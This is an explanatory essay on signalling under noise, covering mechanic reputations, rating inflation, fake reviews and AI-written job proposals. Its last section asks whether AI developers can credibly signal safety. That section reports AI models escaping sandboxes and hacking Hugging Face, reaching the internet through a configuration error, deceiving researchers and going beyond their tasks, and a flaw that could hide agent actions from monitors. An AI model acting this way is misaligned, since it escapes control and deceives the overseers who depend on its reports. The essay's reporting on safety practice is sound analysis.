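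Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer's payoff is 1 from the right repair and −2 from the wrong one. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, but a bad one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes once and sees which repairs earlier customers got, but not which ones they needed.

An honest mechanic who always does the right repair replaces half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If 1% of mechanics are bad at the start, customers would keep hiring a mechanic until they saw eight replacements in a row.

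An honest mechanic has replaced seven engines, and the next car also needs a new one. Replacing it gives the mechanic a payoff of 1 but ends their career. A tune-up gives a payoff of -2 but proves the mechanic is honest, because bad mechanics never do tune-ups, and customers will then keep coming. A mechanic who values each customer at more than three-quarters of the one before will do the tune-up even though the car needs a new engine.

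The eighth customer can foresee this. An honest mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either way the customer would lose 0.5 on average, so the customer stays away. Replacing seven engines in a row is therefore enough to end a career, and an honest mechanic who has replaced six has the same temptation. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, although 99% of mechanics are honest.

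This argument, which Mailath and Samuelson also present, assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but Wolitzky shows that the honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

The customers see every repair perfectly, but a new engine is a noisy sign of dishonesty because some cars need one. If later customers could learn which repairs were necessary, an honest replacement would no longer count against the mechanic, and the temptation would disappear.

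Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) identify two key conditions for this kind of failure. Customers must be free to stay away, and every action that would attract them must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. The failure doesn't occur if enough mechanics are committed to the right repair. With the payoffs above, customers would always hire if more than a third of mechanics were committed. A small share doesn't help much, because honest but uncommitted mechanics still want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can also be avoided when everyone involved has long-run objectives, as a returning customer might.

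Advisers can face a similar temptation. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, which Wolitzky also covers, a bad adviser always wants the same decision, and a good one wants whatever is best for the person deciding. Both care much more about the next decision than the first. If good and bad advisers gave different advice, each would switch to whichever advice made them look better, so in equilibrium the first round of advice contains no information.

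### Who would choose the noise?

In the first accept-or-refuse example, the observer and the good types would choose perfect accuracy, while bad types would choose 0.6. But an observer who expects imitation may want some noise. Si and Zhou cite work by Perez-Richet and Skreta in which the best test includes deliberate randomness to deter low types from falsifying their results.

Often the choice belongs to a third party, such as an online marketplace that rates its sellers and takes a commission on each sale. Suppose half the sellers are good, the platform knows which ones, and buyers have the usual threshold of 0.6. If the platform labels sellers accurately, buyers accept half of them. If it also labels two-thirds of the bad sellers as good, a seller with a good label has a reputation of exactly 0.6, and buyers who accept at the threshold accept 83% of sellers. Commission rises by two-thirds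 and good sellers lose nothing, but buyers' average payoff falls from 1 to 0.

This example keeps the mix of sellers fixed. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) lets sellers switch to whichever type makes more money. Good sellers deliver, and each sale is worth r to the buyer and r to the seller, where r is less than 1. Bad sellers don't deliver, so they gain 1 and the buyer loses 1. Sellers pay a commission c on every sale. The platform gives a good label to a share α of good sellers and a share β of bad ones.

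If nearly all sellers are good, buyers ignore the labels, and bad sellers multiply because they make more per sale. Once there are enough bad sellers, buyers avoid anyone with a bad label, which favours good sellers again as long as

α(r − c) > β(1 − c)

The share of good sellers settles at

(1 − β) / (r(1 − α) + 1 − β)

If the condition fails, good sellers can't compete and trade stops, so the platform can inflate ratings only up to a limit. With r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and α = 0.9, the limit on β is 42%. The table compares two values of β below that limit.

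| Bad sellers with a good label | Share of good sellers | Buyer's payoff per visit | Visits that end in a sale, if buyers toss a coin | Visits that end in a sale, if both types earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.69 | 91.5% | 89% |
| 40% | 88% | 0.62 | 91.9% | 84% |

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin conclude that the platform earns more when it mislabels more bad sellers. This depends on the assumption that buyers who see a bad label decide by coin toss, because at the stable mix they are indifferent between buying and not buying. But in the first row bad sellers would then earn 0.15 per visit and good ones 0.12, so more sellers would turn bad and the mix wouldn't be stable. It is stable only if buyers buy from sellers with bad labels just often enough for both types to earn the same. The last column makes this correction, and sales then fall as mislabelling increases. The same happens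 at other values whenever some good sellers get bad labels. The case for inflation is therefore much stronger when the mix of sellers is fixed than when sellers can adapt. Buyers lose from inflation in both cases.

If accuracy costs the platform nothing, its best policy in the model is to label every good seller correctly. The formula then gives a market with no bad sellers, so β does not affect revenue as long as it stays below the limit. When accuracy is costly, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that the platform may pay to make bad sellers harder to recognise, though this result also relies on the coin toss.

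The commission takes a larger share of a good seller's profit than of a bad seller's, so raising c from 0.45 to 0.72 in the example lowers the limit on β from 65% to 42%. A platform that charges high fees therefore needs fairly accurate labels to keep good sellers in business. When Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin let the platform choose its own fee, the platform usually takes more than 80% of what a good seller gains from a sale. The higher fees hurt sellers, but buyers can benefit from the more accurate labels that follow.

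### Gains and losses from more noise

| Condition | Good types | Bad types | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses the signal, and pay equals reputation | Lose | Gain | Breaks even |
| Nobody chooses the signal, and the observer still accepts only good readings | Lose | Gain | Loses |
| Noise leads a doubtful observer to refuse everyone | Lose | Lose | Loses |
| Noise leads a trusting observer to accept everyone | Gain | Gain | Loses |
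| Pay equals reputation, and noise ends costly signalling | Gain | Gain | Breaks even |
| Noise stops bad types from imitating, but good types still make an effort (accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7) | Gain | Gain | Gains |
| Noise makes effort pointless for good types too (accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.6) | Lose | Lose | Loses |
| The agent meets two observers in turn (accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75) | Gain | Gain | The first loses |
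| Talk is free, the sender's interests partly match the observer's, and the noise is slight | Senders gain | None in the model | Gains |
| Customers can't tell whether a repair was necessary | Lose | Lose | Loses |
| A platform gives some bad sellers good labels, and the mix of sellers is fixed | No change | Gain | Loses, while the platform gains |

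## What have experiments and real markets shown?

Laboratory experimenters can assign each subject a type and decide how much noise to add, which nobody can do in a real market. Two experiments from around 2011 tested the theory of noisy effort this way.

In *Noisy signaling*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) compared behaviour at different levels of noise in a game based on Spence's. As noise increased, good types who wanted to stand out spent more, as the theory predicts. Subjects also shifted from separating to pooling. At medium and high noise, both separating and pooling are equilibria, so the theory alone doesn't predict which will occur. The 2009 version of *Noisy signaling* treats noise as the factor that selects between them in practice.

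The third finding contradicts the theory. With little noise and an unfavourable prior, the game has no separating equilibrium, but subjects separated and kept doing so. De Haan and colleagues explain this with a simple learning model, in which players repeat what has worked, copy others and update their beliefs about how others play.

In the worked example of noisy effort, the theory similarly predicts that full separation breaks down at accuracies above 0.75, because bad types begin to imitate. If people still separate at those accuracies in practice, precise signals harm the observer less than the theory implies. However, bad types with more practice, or more to gain, might still find the opportunity to imitate that these subjects missed.

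### Noise when good types are rare and when they are common

In *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, Jeitschko and Normann (2011) used one level of noise and varied the prior instead. Their 160 subjects in Bonn played workers and personnel managers for 40 rounds, with changing partners, and swapped roles every five rounds. Each worker chose an effort level for a test. A bad type's preferred level was 40 and a good type's was 50, and any other level cost the worker half the square of the difference. Matching a good type's preferred effort therefore cost a bad type 50. A job was worth 100 to either type, and the manager earned 100 for hiring a good type or refusing a bad one.

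In half the sessions, the manager saw the worker's exact effort. In the other half, the computer added a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Good types made up either one-third or two-thirds of workers.

When good types are common, a manager who learns nothing should hire everyone. Without noise, both types should therefore pool at an effort of 50. With noise, a little extra effort always improves a worker's chances, so both types should exceed their preferred levels. Good types should still choose more effort than bad ones. When good types are rare, the two types should separate with or without noise. The table shows averages from the second half of the rounds, with the predictions in brackets.

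| Share of good types | Noise | Bad types' effort | Good types' effort | Bad types hired | Good types hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | No | 44.3 (40) | 51.6 (54.1) | 23% (0%) | 61% (100%) |
| One-third | Yes | 45.2 (42.5) | 52.8 (55) | 27% (6%) | 61% (83%) |
| Two-thirds | No | 46.9 (50) | 51.0 (50) | 47% (100%) | 86% (100%) |
| Two-thirds | Yes | 45.7 (48) | 51.5 (54) | 57% (49%) | 83% (88%) |

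When good types were common, the gap in effort between the types was 4.0 without noise and 5.8 with it. The predicted gaps were 0 and 6. The difference between the two observed gaps just misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057). The evidence that noise increases signalling in general is stronger. With noise, 63% of workers' choices were above their preferred level, compared with 48% without it.

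Noise also changed how bad types imitated. In the noisy sessions, 39% of their choices were between 40 and 50, compared with 6% in the sessions without noise. An exact reading of 45 reveals a bad type, so without noise it should imitate fully or not at all, but partial imitation can succeed when readings are noisy. The worked example couldn't show partial imitation because effort there was all or nothing.

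Jeitschko and Normann also predicted that the rarer type would exceed its preferred effort by more. But bad types exceeded theirs by more in every group. Their excess was about twice that of good types when good types were rare and nearly four times when bad types were rare, so the prediction holds only in relative terms.

When good types are common, noise should break up the pooling and raise the share of workers whom managers judge correctly from 67% to 76%. In the laboratory, hiring rates imply that managers were right about 75% of the time without noise and 70% with it. They had less to gain from noise than predicted because bad types hadn't fully pooled without it. Noise should also have lowered the hiring rate of bad types, but that rate rose from 47% to 57%. None of the differences in hiring between noisy and noiseless sessions was statistically significant, so the experiment provides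 no evidence that noise helped managers or hurt bad types.

The predictions were more accurate with noise in 12 of 14 comparisons. Jeitschko and Normann think this is because noise in the model resembles the mistakes that people make anyway. The noisy model predicts that managers will sometimes hire the wrong worker, which the noiseless model rules out. They accept that, if so, the noisy model is partly right for the wrong reason.

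### Can people tell who will cheat?

In the laboratory games described so far, the signal was a number on a screen. In Frank's model of conscience, the signals are faces and voices, and the model works only if people can use them to judge honesty better than chance. Frank tested this in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Strangers talked in small groups for up to half an hour, then predicted whether the others would cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Frank's joint venture. Their predictions were better than chance.

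Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, report the opposite from 21 sessions with 234 students. The students sat in two groups in full view of each other. They first played five games with unknown partners, which showed how willing each student was to cooperate. Cooperating paid 5 if the partner cooperated and 0 if not, while defecting paid 8 if the partner cooperated and 2 if not. In later games they chose partners from the other group, judging them only by their appearance and movements.

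The students preferred partners who defected, although Myagkov and Orbell had expected them to do no better than chance. The ranges in the table cover two sets of sessions.

| | Students who never cooperated in the first five games | Students who cooperated at least three times |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose them | 7–8% | 21–23% |
| Among the first half picked, when students chose in turn | 56–62% | 19–21% |
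| Received an above-average bid, when students bid for partners | 54–59% | 21–46% |

The right-hand column represents only 27 people, and Myagkov and Orbell report no significance tests. The difference in the second row is too large for chance to be a likely explanation, but other figures are weaker evidence. For example, partners whom somebody chose later cooperated in 79 of 411 cases, and those whom nobody chose cooperated in 13 of 44. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if every case were independent.

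If the result is real, appearance was a misleading signal, with an accuracy below 0.5. An observer who knew this could do better than chance by picking the least appealing partners. The students could not discover this because nobody told them during the games how their chosen partners had behaved.

Conversation is the most obvious difference between the two experiments. Myagkov and Orbell acknowledge that silence may have made defectors harder to spot, but point out that it also gave them fewer ways to deceive. Conversation can also change behaviour, and they cite several studies in which people cooperated much more after making promises to each other. Someone who hears a promise may therefore predict cooperation correctly because the promise made the speaker more cooperative, even if the speaker's face showed no sign of it. Better-than-chance predictions after a conversation are thus only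 weak evidence that people show involuntary signs of honesty.

### How observers judge a track record

Observers can also misread evidence that they see clearly. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) studied forecasters who want to seem well informed. A reporter sees the blue or orange shell of a ball and predicts the colour of its hidden core. The ball is equally likely to come from an informative urn, where shell and core always match, or an uninformative one, where the shell gives no clue to the core. An evaluator sees the prediction and the core, then estimates the chance that the urn was informative, and this estimate is the reporter's reward. The reporter doesn't know which urn it was either, and so is more like Holmström's worker, who doesn't know their own ability, than a cheat who knows they are one.

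Blue cores are always more common than orange ones. A reporter who sees an orange shell should announce orange if blue cores are only slightly more common, but does better by announcing blue if they are much more common. In the second case, every reporter announces blue in equilibrium, so the evaluator learns nothing from the report and should keep the estimate at 50% whatever the core turns out to be.

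Reporters did tell the truth more often when the outcome was less certain. But about a third of reports were truthful even when lying paid better, and experience didn't eliminate this. Evaluators made the larger mistake. When blue was much more common, they gave reporters credit or blame for what was mostly luck, with an average estimate of 56% after a correct blue report and 30% after an incorrect one.

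This mistake led reporters to supply better information. A false blue report carried a heavier penalty when it turned out wrong, so reporters gained less from lying, although they still gained something. In Vong's model, by contrast, firms gain less from good conduct when customers misjudge their records.

### Restaurant grades

When buyers receive better information, the average quality of what they buy can improve because sellers behave better or because buyers move to sellers who were already better. These are very different in the models, since sellers change their conduct only in the first case.

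In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections. In a 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie tried to separate the effect of customers switching to cleaner restaurants from the effect of restaurants becoming cleaner. After the grades were introduced, inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie argued that customers switching restaurants couldn't account for the whole improvement, so kitchens must have become cleaner. This kind of imitation benefits the observer, because a careless owner who cleans the kitchen to get an A serves safer food.

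In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the illness figures with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Illness then fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading, so the decline in Los Angeles is poor evidence that the cards worked. The rise in scores isn't conclusive either, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers.

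### Sellers who pay for reviews

Lingfang Li, Steven Tadelis and Xiaolan Zhou (2020) studied Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace where sellers could offer buyers a rebate for leaving informative feedback, whether or not it was favourable. According to the summary in *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024), high-quality sellers chose to offer the rebate, and this made the market more efficient. The rebate satisfies Spence's condition for an honest signal because good sellers who pay for feedback mostly get praise, while bad sellers would be paying buyers to publish complaints.

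A bad seller who pays only for favourable reviews does not risk buying bad ones. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in large private groups on Facebook and other sites, and then tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks, prices and advertising on Amazon. Sellers of a wide range of products bought reviews. After they stopped, average ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which the paper takes as a sign that most of the products were of low quality. This is evidence about sorting, since the products seem to have been poor all along and the bought reviews hid it for a while.

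Gandhi and colleagues describe a model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas in which mainly high-quality sellers buy fake reviews, so the reviews add information. The model requires demand to rise faster and faster as ratings improve, which Gandhi and colleagues find plausible because ratings affect a product's position in search results. But in their estimates, the products that bought reviews usually had more to gain from them than honest products did.

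Akesson, Hahn and Metcalfe tested how fake reviews affect buyers in an experiment described in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. A representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom shopped on an imitation of Amazon. Each chose among one superior, three average and one inferior product, all at the same price. Fake reviews made shoppers more likely to choose lower-quality products and cost them about 12 cents in welfare for each dollar spent. Educating the shoppers reduced the loss by 44%. Sellers couldn't change anything, so the whole loss came from buyers' mistakes.

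Gandhi and colleagues followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had bought reviews, along with their close competitors. They also surveyed shoppers, who had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were overall but were poor at identifying which products had them. These shoppers resemble the observer in most of the models, who knows how noisy the evidence is but can't tell which signals are wrong.

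Gandhi and colleagues then simulated the market with and without fake reviews. Fake reviews cost consumers about $0.24, or 1% of the price of a typical product. They raised the price of the typical product with bought reviews by $0.23 and lowered the price of its typical honest competitor by $0.06. Sellers who bought reviews earned higher profits, and honest sellers earned less. The simplest models predict these gains and losses when bad types can more easily pass as good ones, but the results come from a simulation, not from observing a market without fake reviews.

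Buyers lose much less than in the shopping experiment, partly because their suspicion of ratings makes sellers compete harder on price. When Gandhi and colleagues kept the fake reviews but assumed that buyers trusted every rating, buyers lost much more. When they removed the fake reviews but left buyers suspicious, buyers were slightly better off than in a market with neither fake reviews nor suspicion, because good sellers could not charge as much for a high rating. Most of the earlier models do not include this effect on prices, because they fix in advance what the observer gains from a good agent.

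It is less clear whether the marketplace itself gains from fake reviews. The 2024 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* estimates that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating fake reviews and the mistrust they cause, but the 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, it was also doubtful whether a platform can profit by letting bad sellers look good.

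### Job applications after ChatGPT

AI writing tools have made written job applications a less reliable signal for employers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. It used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

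Before AI writing tools were common, workers who spent more time on a proposal wrote one that fit the job better, and they were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on fit improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, employers paid much less attention to fit, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that workers spent more time on tended to fit the job less well.

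This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI also changed workers' productivity and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore used the earlier data to estimate a version of Spence's model with noise, in which more able workers need less effort to write a good proposal. The estimated correlation between the signal and ability was 0.55, so the signal accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in ability. Everything else that employers could observe about workers, including their reputation on the platform, accounted for about 3%.

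They then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs of doing the job, so they lost out when only price mattered. The model holds each worker's ability fixed, so these results reflect only changes in who gets hired, not any change in how hard people work once hired.

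| Effect of losing the signal | Change |
|---|---|
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Employers hired less able people but paid them less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the simple model where pay equals reputation, the observer also breaks even when the signal gets worse. In that model, both types can gain when noise ends costly signalling. In this case, workers saved all the time they had spent on proposals but were still worse off as a group.

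*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), the study of cover letters by Cui, Dias and Ye, also uses data from Freelancer.com, but Cui and colleagues are more optimistic about what employers can use in place of cover letters. They expect AI to do more harm in markets where credible alternatives such as work histories are scarcer. Galdin and Silbert's figure of 3% suggests that the alternatives on Freelancer.com were already weak. But they estimated it from a period when employers could still rely on proposals, and workers may since have found other ways to show their ability. Cui and colleagues also note that Freelancer.com limits how many applications a worker can send. Without such a limit, AI could greatly increase the number of applications employers receive as well as make each one less informative.

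The simulation gives more evidence about who gets hired than about who ends up better off. An able worker who gets fewer jobs also spends less time on proposals, and one of the least able workers who gets more jobs may earn less on each. To measure how noise affects each type's welfare, an experimenter would have to vary the accuracy of the signal and record what good and bad types earn after subtracting the cost of their effort. The experiment would also have to let wages or prices adjust, because those adjustments largely determined who bore the loss in both the Amazon and Freelancer.com simulations.

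## Can AI developers credibly signal that they are safe?

A company that builds advanced AI knows far more about its own safety work than outsiders do. Its type depends on how much money or speed it is willing to give up for safety and how competent it is at making systems safe. A willing developer may still test its models in an environment they can break out of, and a competent one may decide that good safeguards aren't worth the delay. Below, a careful developer is both willing and competent, and any other developer is careless.

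The observers also differ in what they have to decide. Governments decide whether to restrict a developer, businesses whether to buy from it, and rivals whether they can risk slowing down. Others could be harmed but have no decision to make. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models.

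Spence's condition for an honest signal suggests a test for anything a developer does to show that it is safe. The action should be a greater burden for a careless developer than for a careful one, and outsiders should be able to see whether the developer carried it out.

Suppose a developer can promise to stop work whenever its safeguards fall short. It loses 4 units of value if it stops, and the trust that the promise earns is worth 1 unit. A careful developer's safeguards fall short 10% of the time and a careless one's 50%. If both kept the promise, the careful developer would lose 0.4 units on average and the careless one 2, so only the careful one would make the promise.

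A careless developer may prefer to make the promise and break it. If outsiders catch a breach with probability p, and the developer then loses 5, its average loss from promising is 0.5 × 5p. This exceeds the value of trust only if outsiders catch more than 40% of breaches. If trust were worth 3, even perfect detection would not deter the careless developer from promising, because it could keep the promise and lose only 2.

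### Four ways to pay for a signal

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI companies and governments in a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*. The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* argues that in international politics, governments need a way to make their intentions believable, because statements are easy to make but accidental escalation harms everyone.

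*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the idea to states by examining how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It distinguishes four kinds of cost, and the last column of the table extends these to companies.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge |
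| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A pause in training |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A permanent safety team |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some by keeping its word | A deposit that it forfeits by breaking a rule |

Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs are poor ways to show restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it can later dominate its rivals. It will bear any such cost that a restrained state would, so observers can't use these costs to tell the two apart.

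Penalties that depend on later conduct are more promising, but they have to exceed what the sender could gain by breaking its word. That may be impossible if the sender becomes so powerful that today's penalties are trivial to it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem. Most signalling models assume that a sender's type is permanent, but governments change and so do the aims of the people in them.

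Both problems affect companies. A developer far ahead of its rivals has less to fear from angry customers, and new managers can make a careful developer careless. But a company is normally still subject to the courts, while a state with overwhelming power may answer to nobody.

The sender could also make it impossible to break the promise, for example by building only AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them. But nobody yet knows how to make refusals fully reliable. Adversaries would also need to know that no secret systems exist, which might require intrusive checks such as tracking large amounts of computing power.

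Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure what the United States can do or wants to do. A combination of imperfect signals may then be enough to keep them from the extreme step of a preventive attack. Even weak evidence can likewise change the decision of any observer whose belief is just short of its acceptance threshold.

### Promises

Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy describing the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The pledge passed the first part of the test, because a careless developer would have to pause more often. It did worse on the second, because Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

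Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, cites this as a reason to doubt what the company stands for. A kinder reading is that Anthropic openly withdrew a promise it no longer expected to keep, instead of leaving it in place and ignoring it. Either way, observers learned that withdrawing such a promise brings mostly criticism, and that Anthropic was willing to accept that. They now have less reason to rely on similar promises from any developer unless something stronger than criticism enforces them.

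The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A careless developer can sign as easily as a careful one. Both Anthropic and OpenAI signed, so the signatures don't help anyone tell them apart, which signaling theory calls pooling. The Accord may still change what the signatories do.

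Courts could punish false assurances more heavily. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office claims that OpenAI told the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations. If the state wins, developers will have reason to expect penalties for misleading claims about safety. These penalties would fall mainly on careless developers, because they have more to hide.

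### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models at least twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

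OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

These acts took OpenAI time and probably lost it sales, but a careless developer would have lost about as much by doing the same. The acts also have other possible explanations.

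| Act | As a sign of care | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | OpenAI put safety before speed | Another breakout soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have increased its legal exposure |
| September pause | OpenAI stopped until it had repaired its defences | Bonta opened an investigation that month, and escaping agents can damage OpenAI's own systems |
| Cancelled release | OpenAI gave up a major product because it was unsafe | A model that ignores instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI had launched three others that month |

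The legal explanation fits the September decisions better than the August pause, which came before Bonta's investigation. But any company in OpenAI's position could have expected lawsuits as soon as the attack on Hugging Face became public.

As a made-up example, suppose that after a publicised breakout, 90% of careful developers would pause, and so would 60% of careless ones, because they fear the courts. A pause then multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by only 1.5, which raises its reputation from 0.5 to 0.6. Carrying on would lower it to 0.2, so pausing after an incident mainly keeps a developer from looking much worse.

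A pause that no incident had prompted could be much stronger evidence. If 20% of careful developers and 2% of careless ones would pause in this way, doing so would multiply the odds that a developer is careful by 10. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims some credit of this kind in his reply to Calvin, listing costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and filtering heavily for biological risks. Amodei accepts that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but does think that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

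A pause is also hard to see from outside. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, more than three weeks after it did. Until then, the public could not easily tell whether the pause was still on.

OpenAI's work during the pause is better evidence of competence. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The attacking agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The exercise is evidence that OpenAI can find serious flaws, but also that its earlier defences had them.

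Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

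### Letting evaluators in

A developer that invites outsiders to look for problems, and lets them publish what they find, passes both parts of the test. A careless developer has more to lose from this because it has more problems to find. The Taobao rebate for feedback, whether favourable or not, deterred bad sellers in the same way.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September 2026 commitment that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same kind of access.

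Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the timing of access matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks may come from unreleased models that a company uses internally, and cancelling a release doesn't necessarily remove those risks.

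The two companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. According to two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before.

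Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced pilots involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Evaluators may talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
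| Outside their access | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything beyond the agreed scope, and internal chat |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Use of what staff tell them | Same publication rights as for other findings | Only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

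Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms. Apollo Research's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes Apollo's terms, as do Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

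Both arrangements reveal more than a promise or a pause, and METR's comes closer to what Amodei and Altman pledged. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. A developer that can block unfavourable reports is much like a seller that pays only for good reviews.

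At OpenAI, each evaluator examines something different. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for doing tasks well. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

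Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* links the programme to the Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, doesn't mention the pledge. A developer that has made both a strong promise and a weak one can choose which to be judged by. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. If so, the pilots may be a first step towards what Altman promised, and the reports and any wider access that follow will be better evidence than the announcement.

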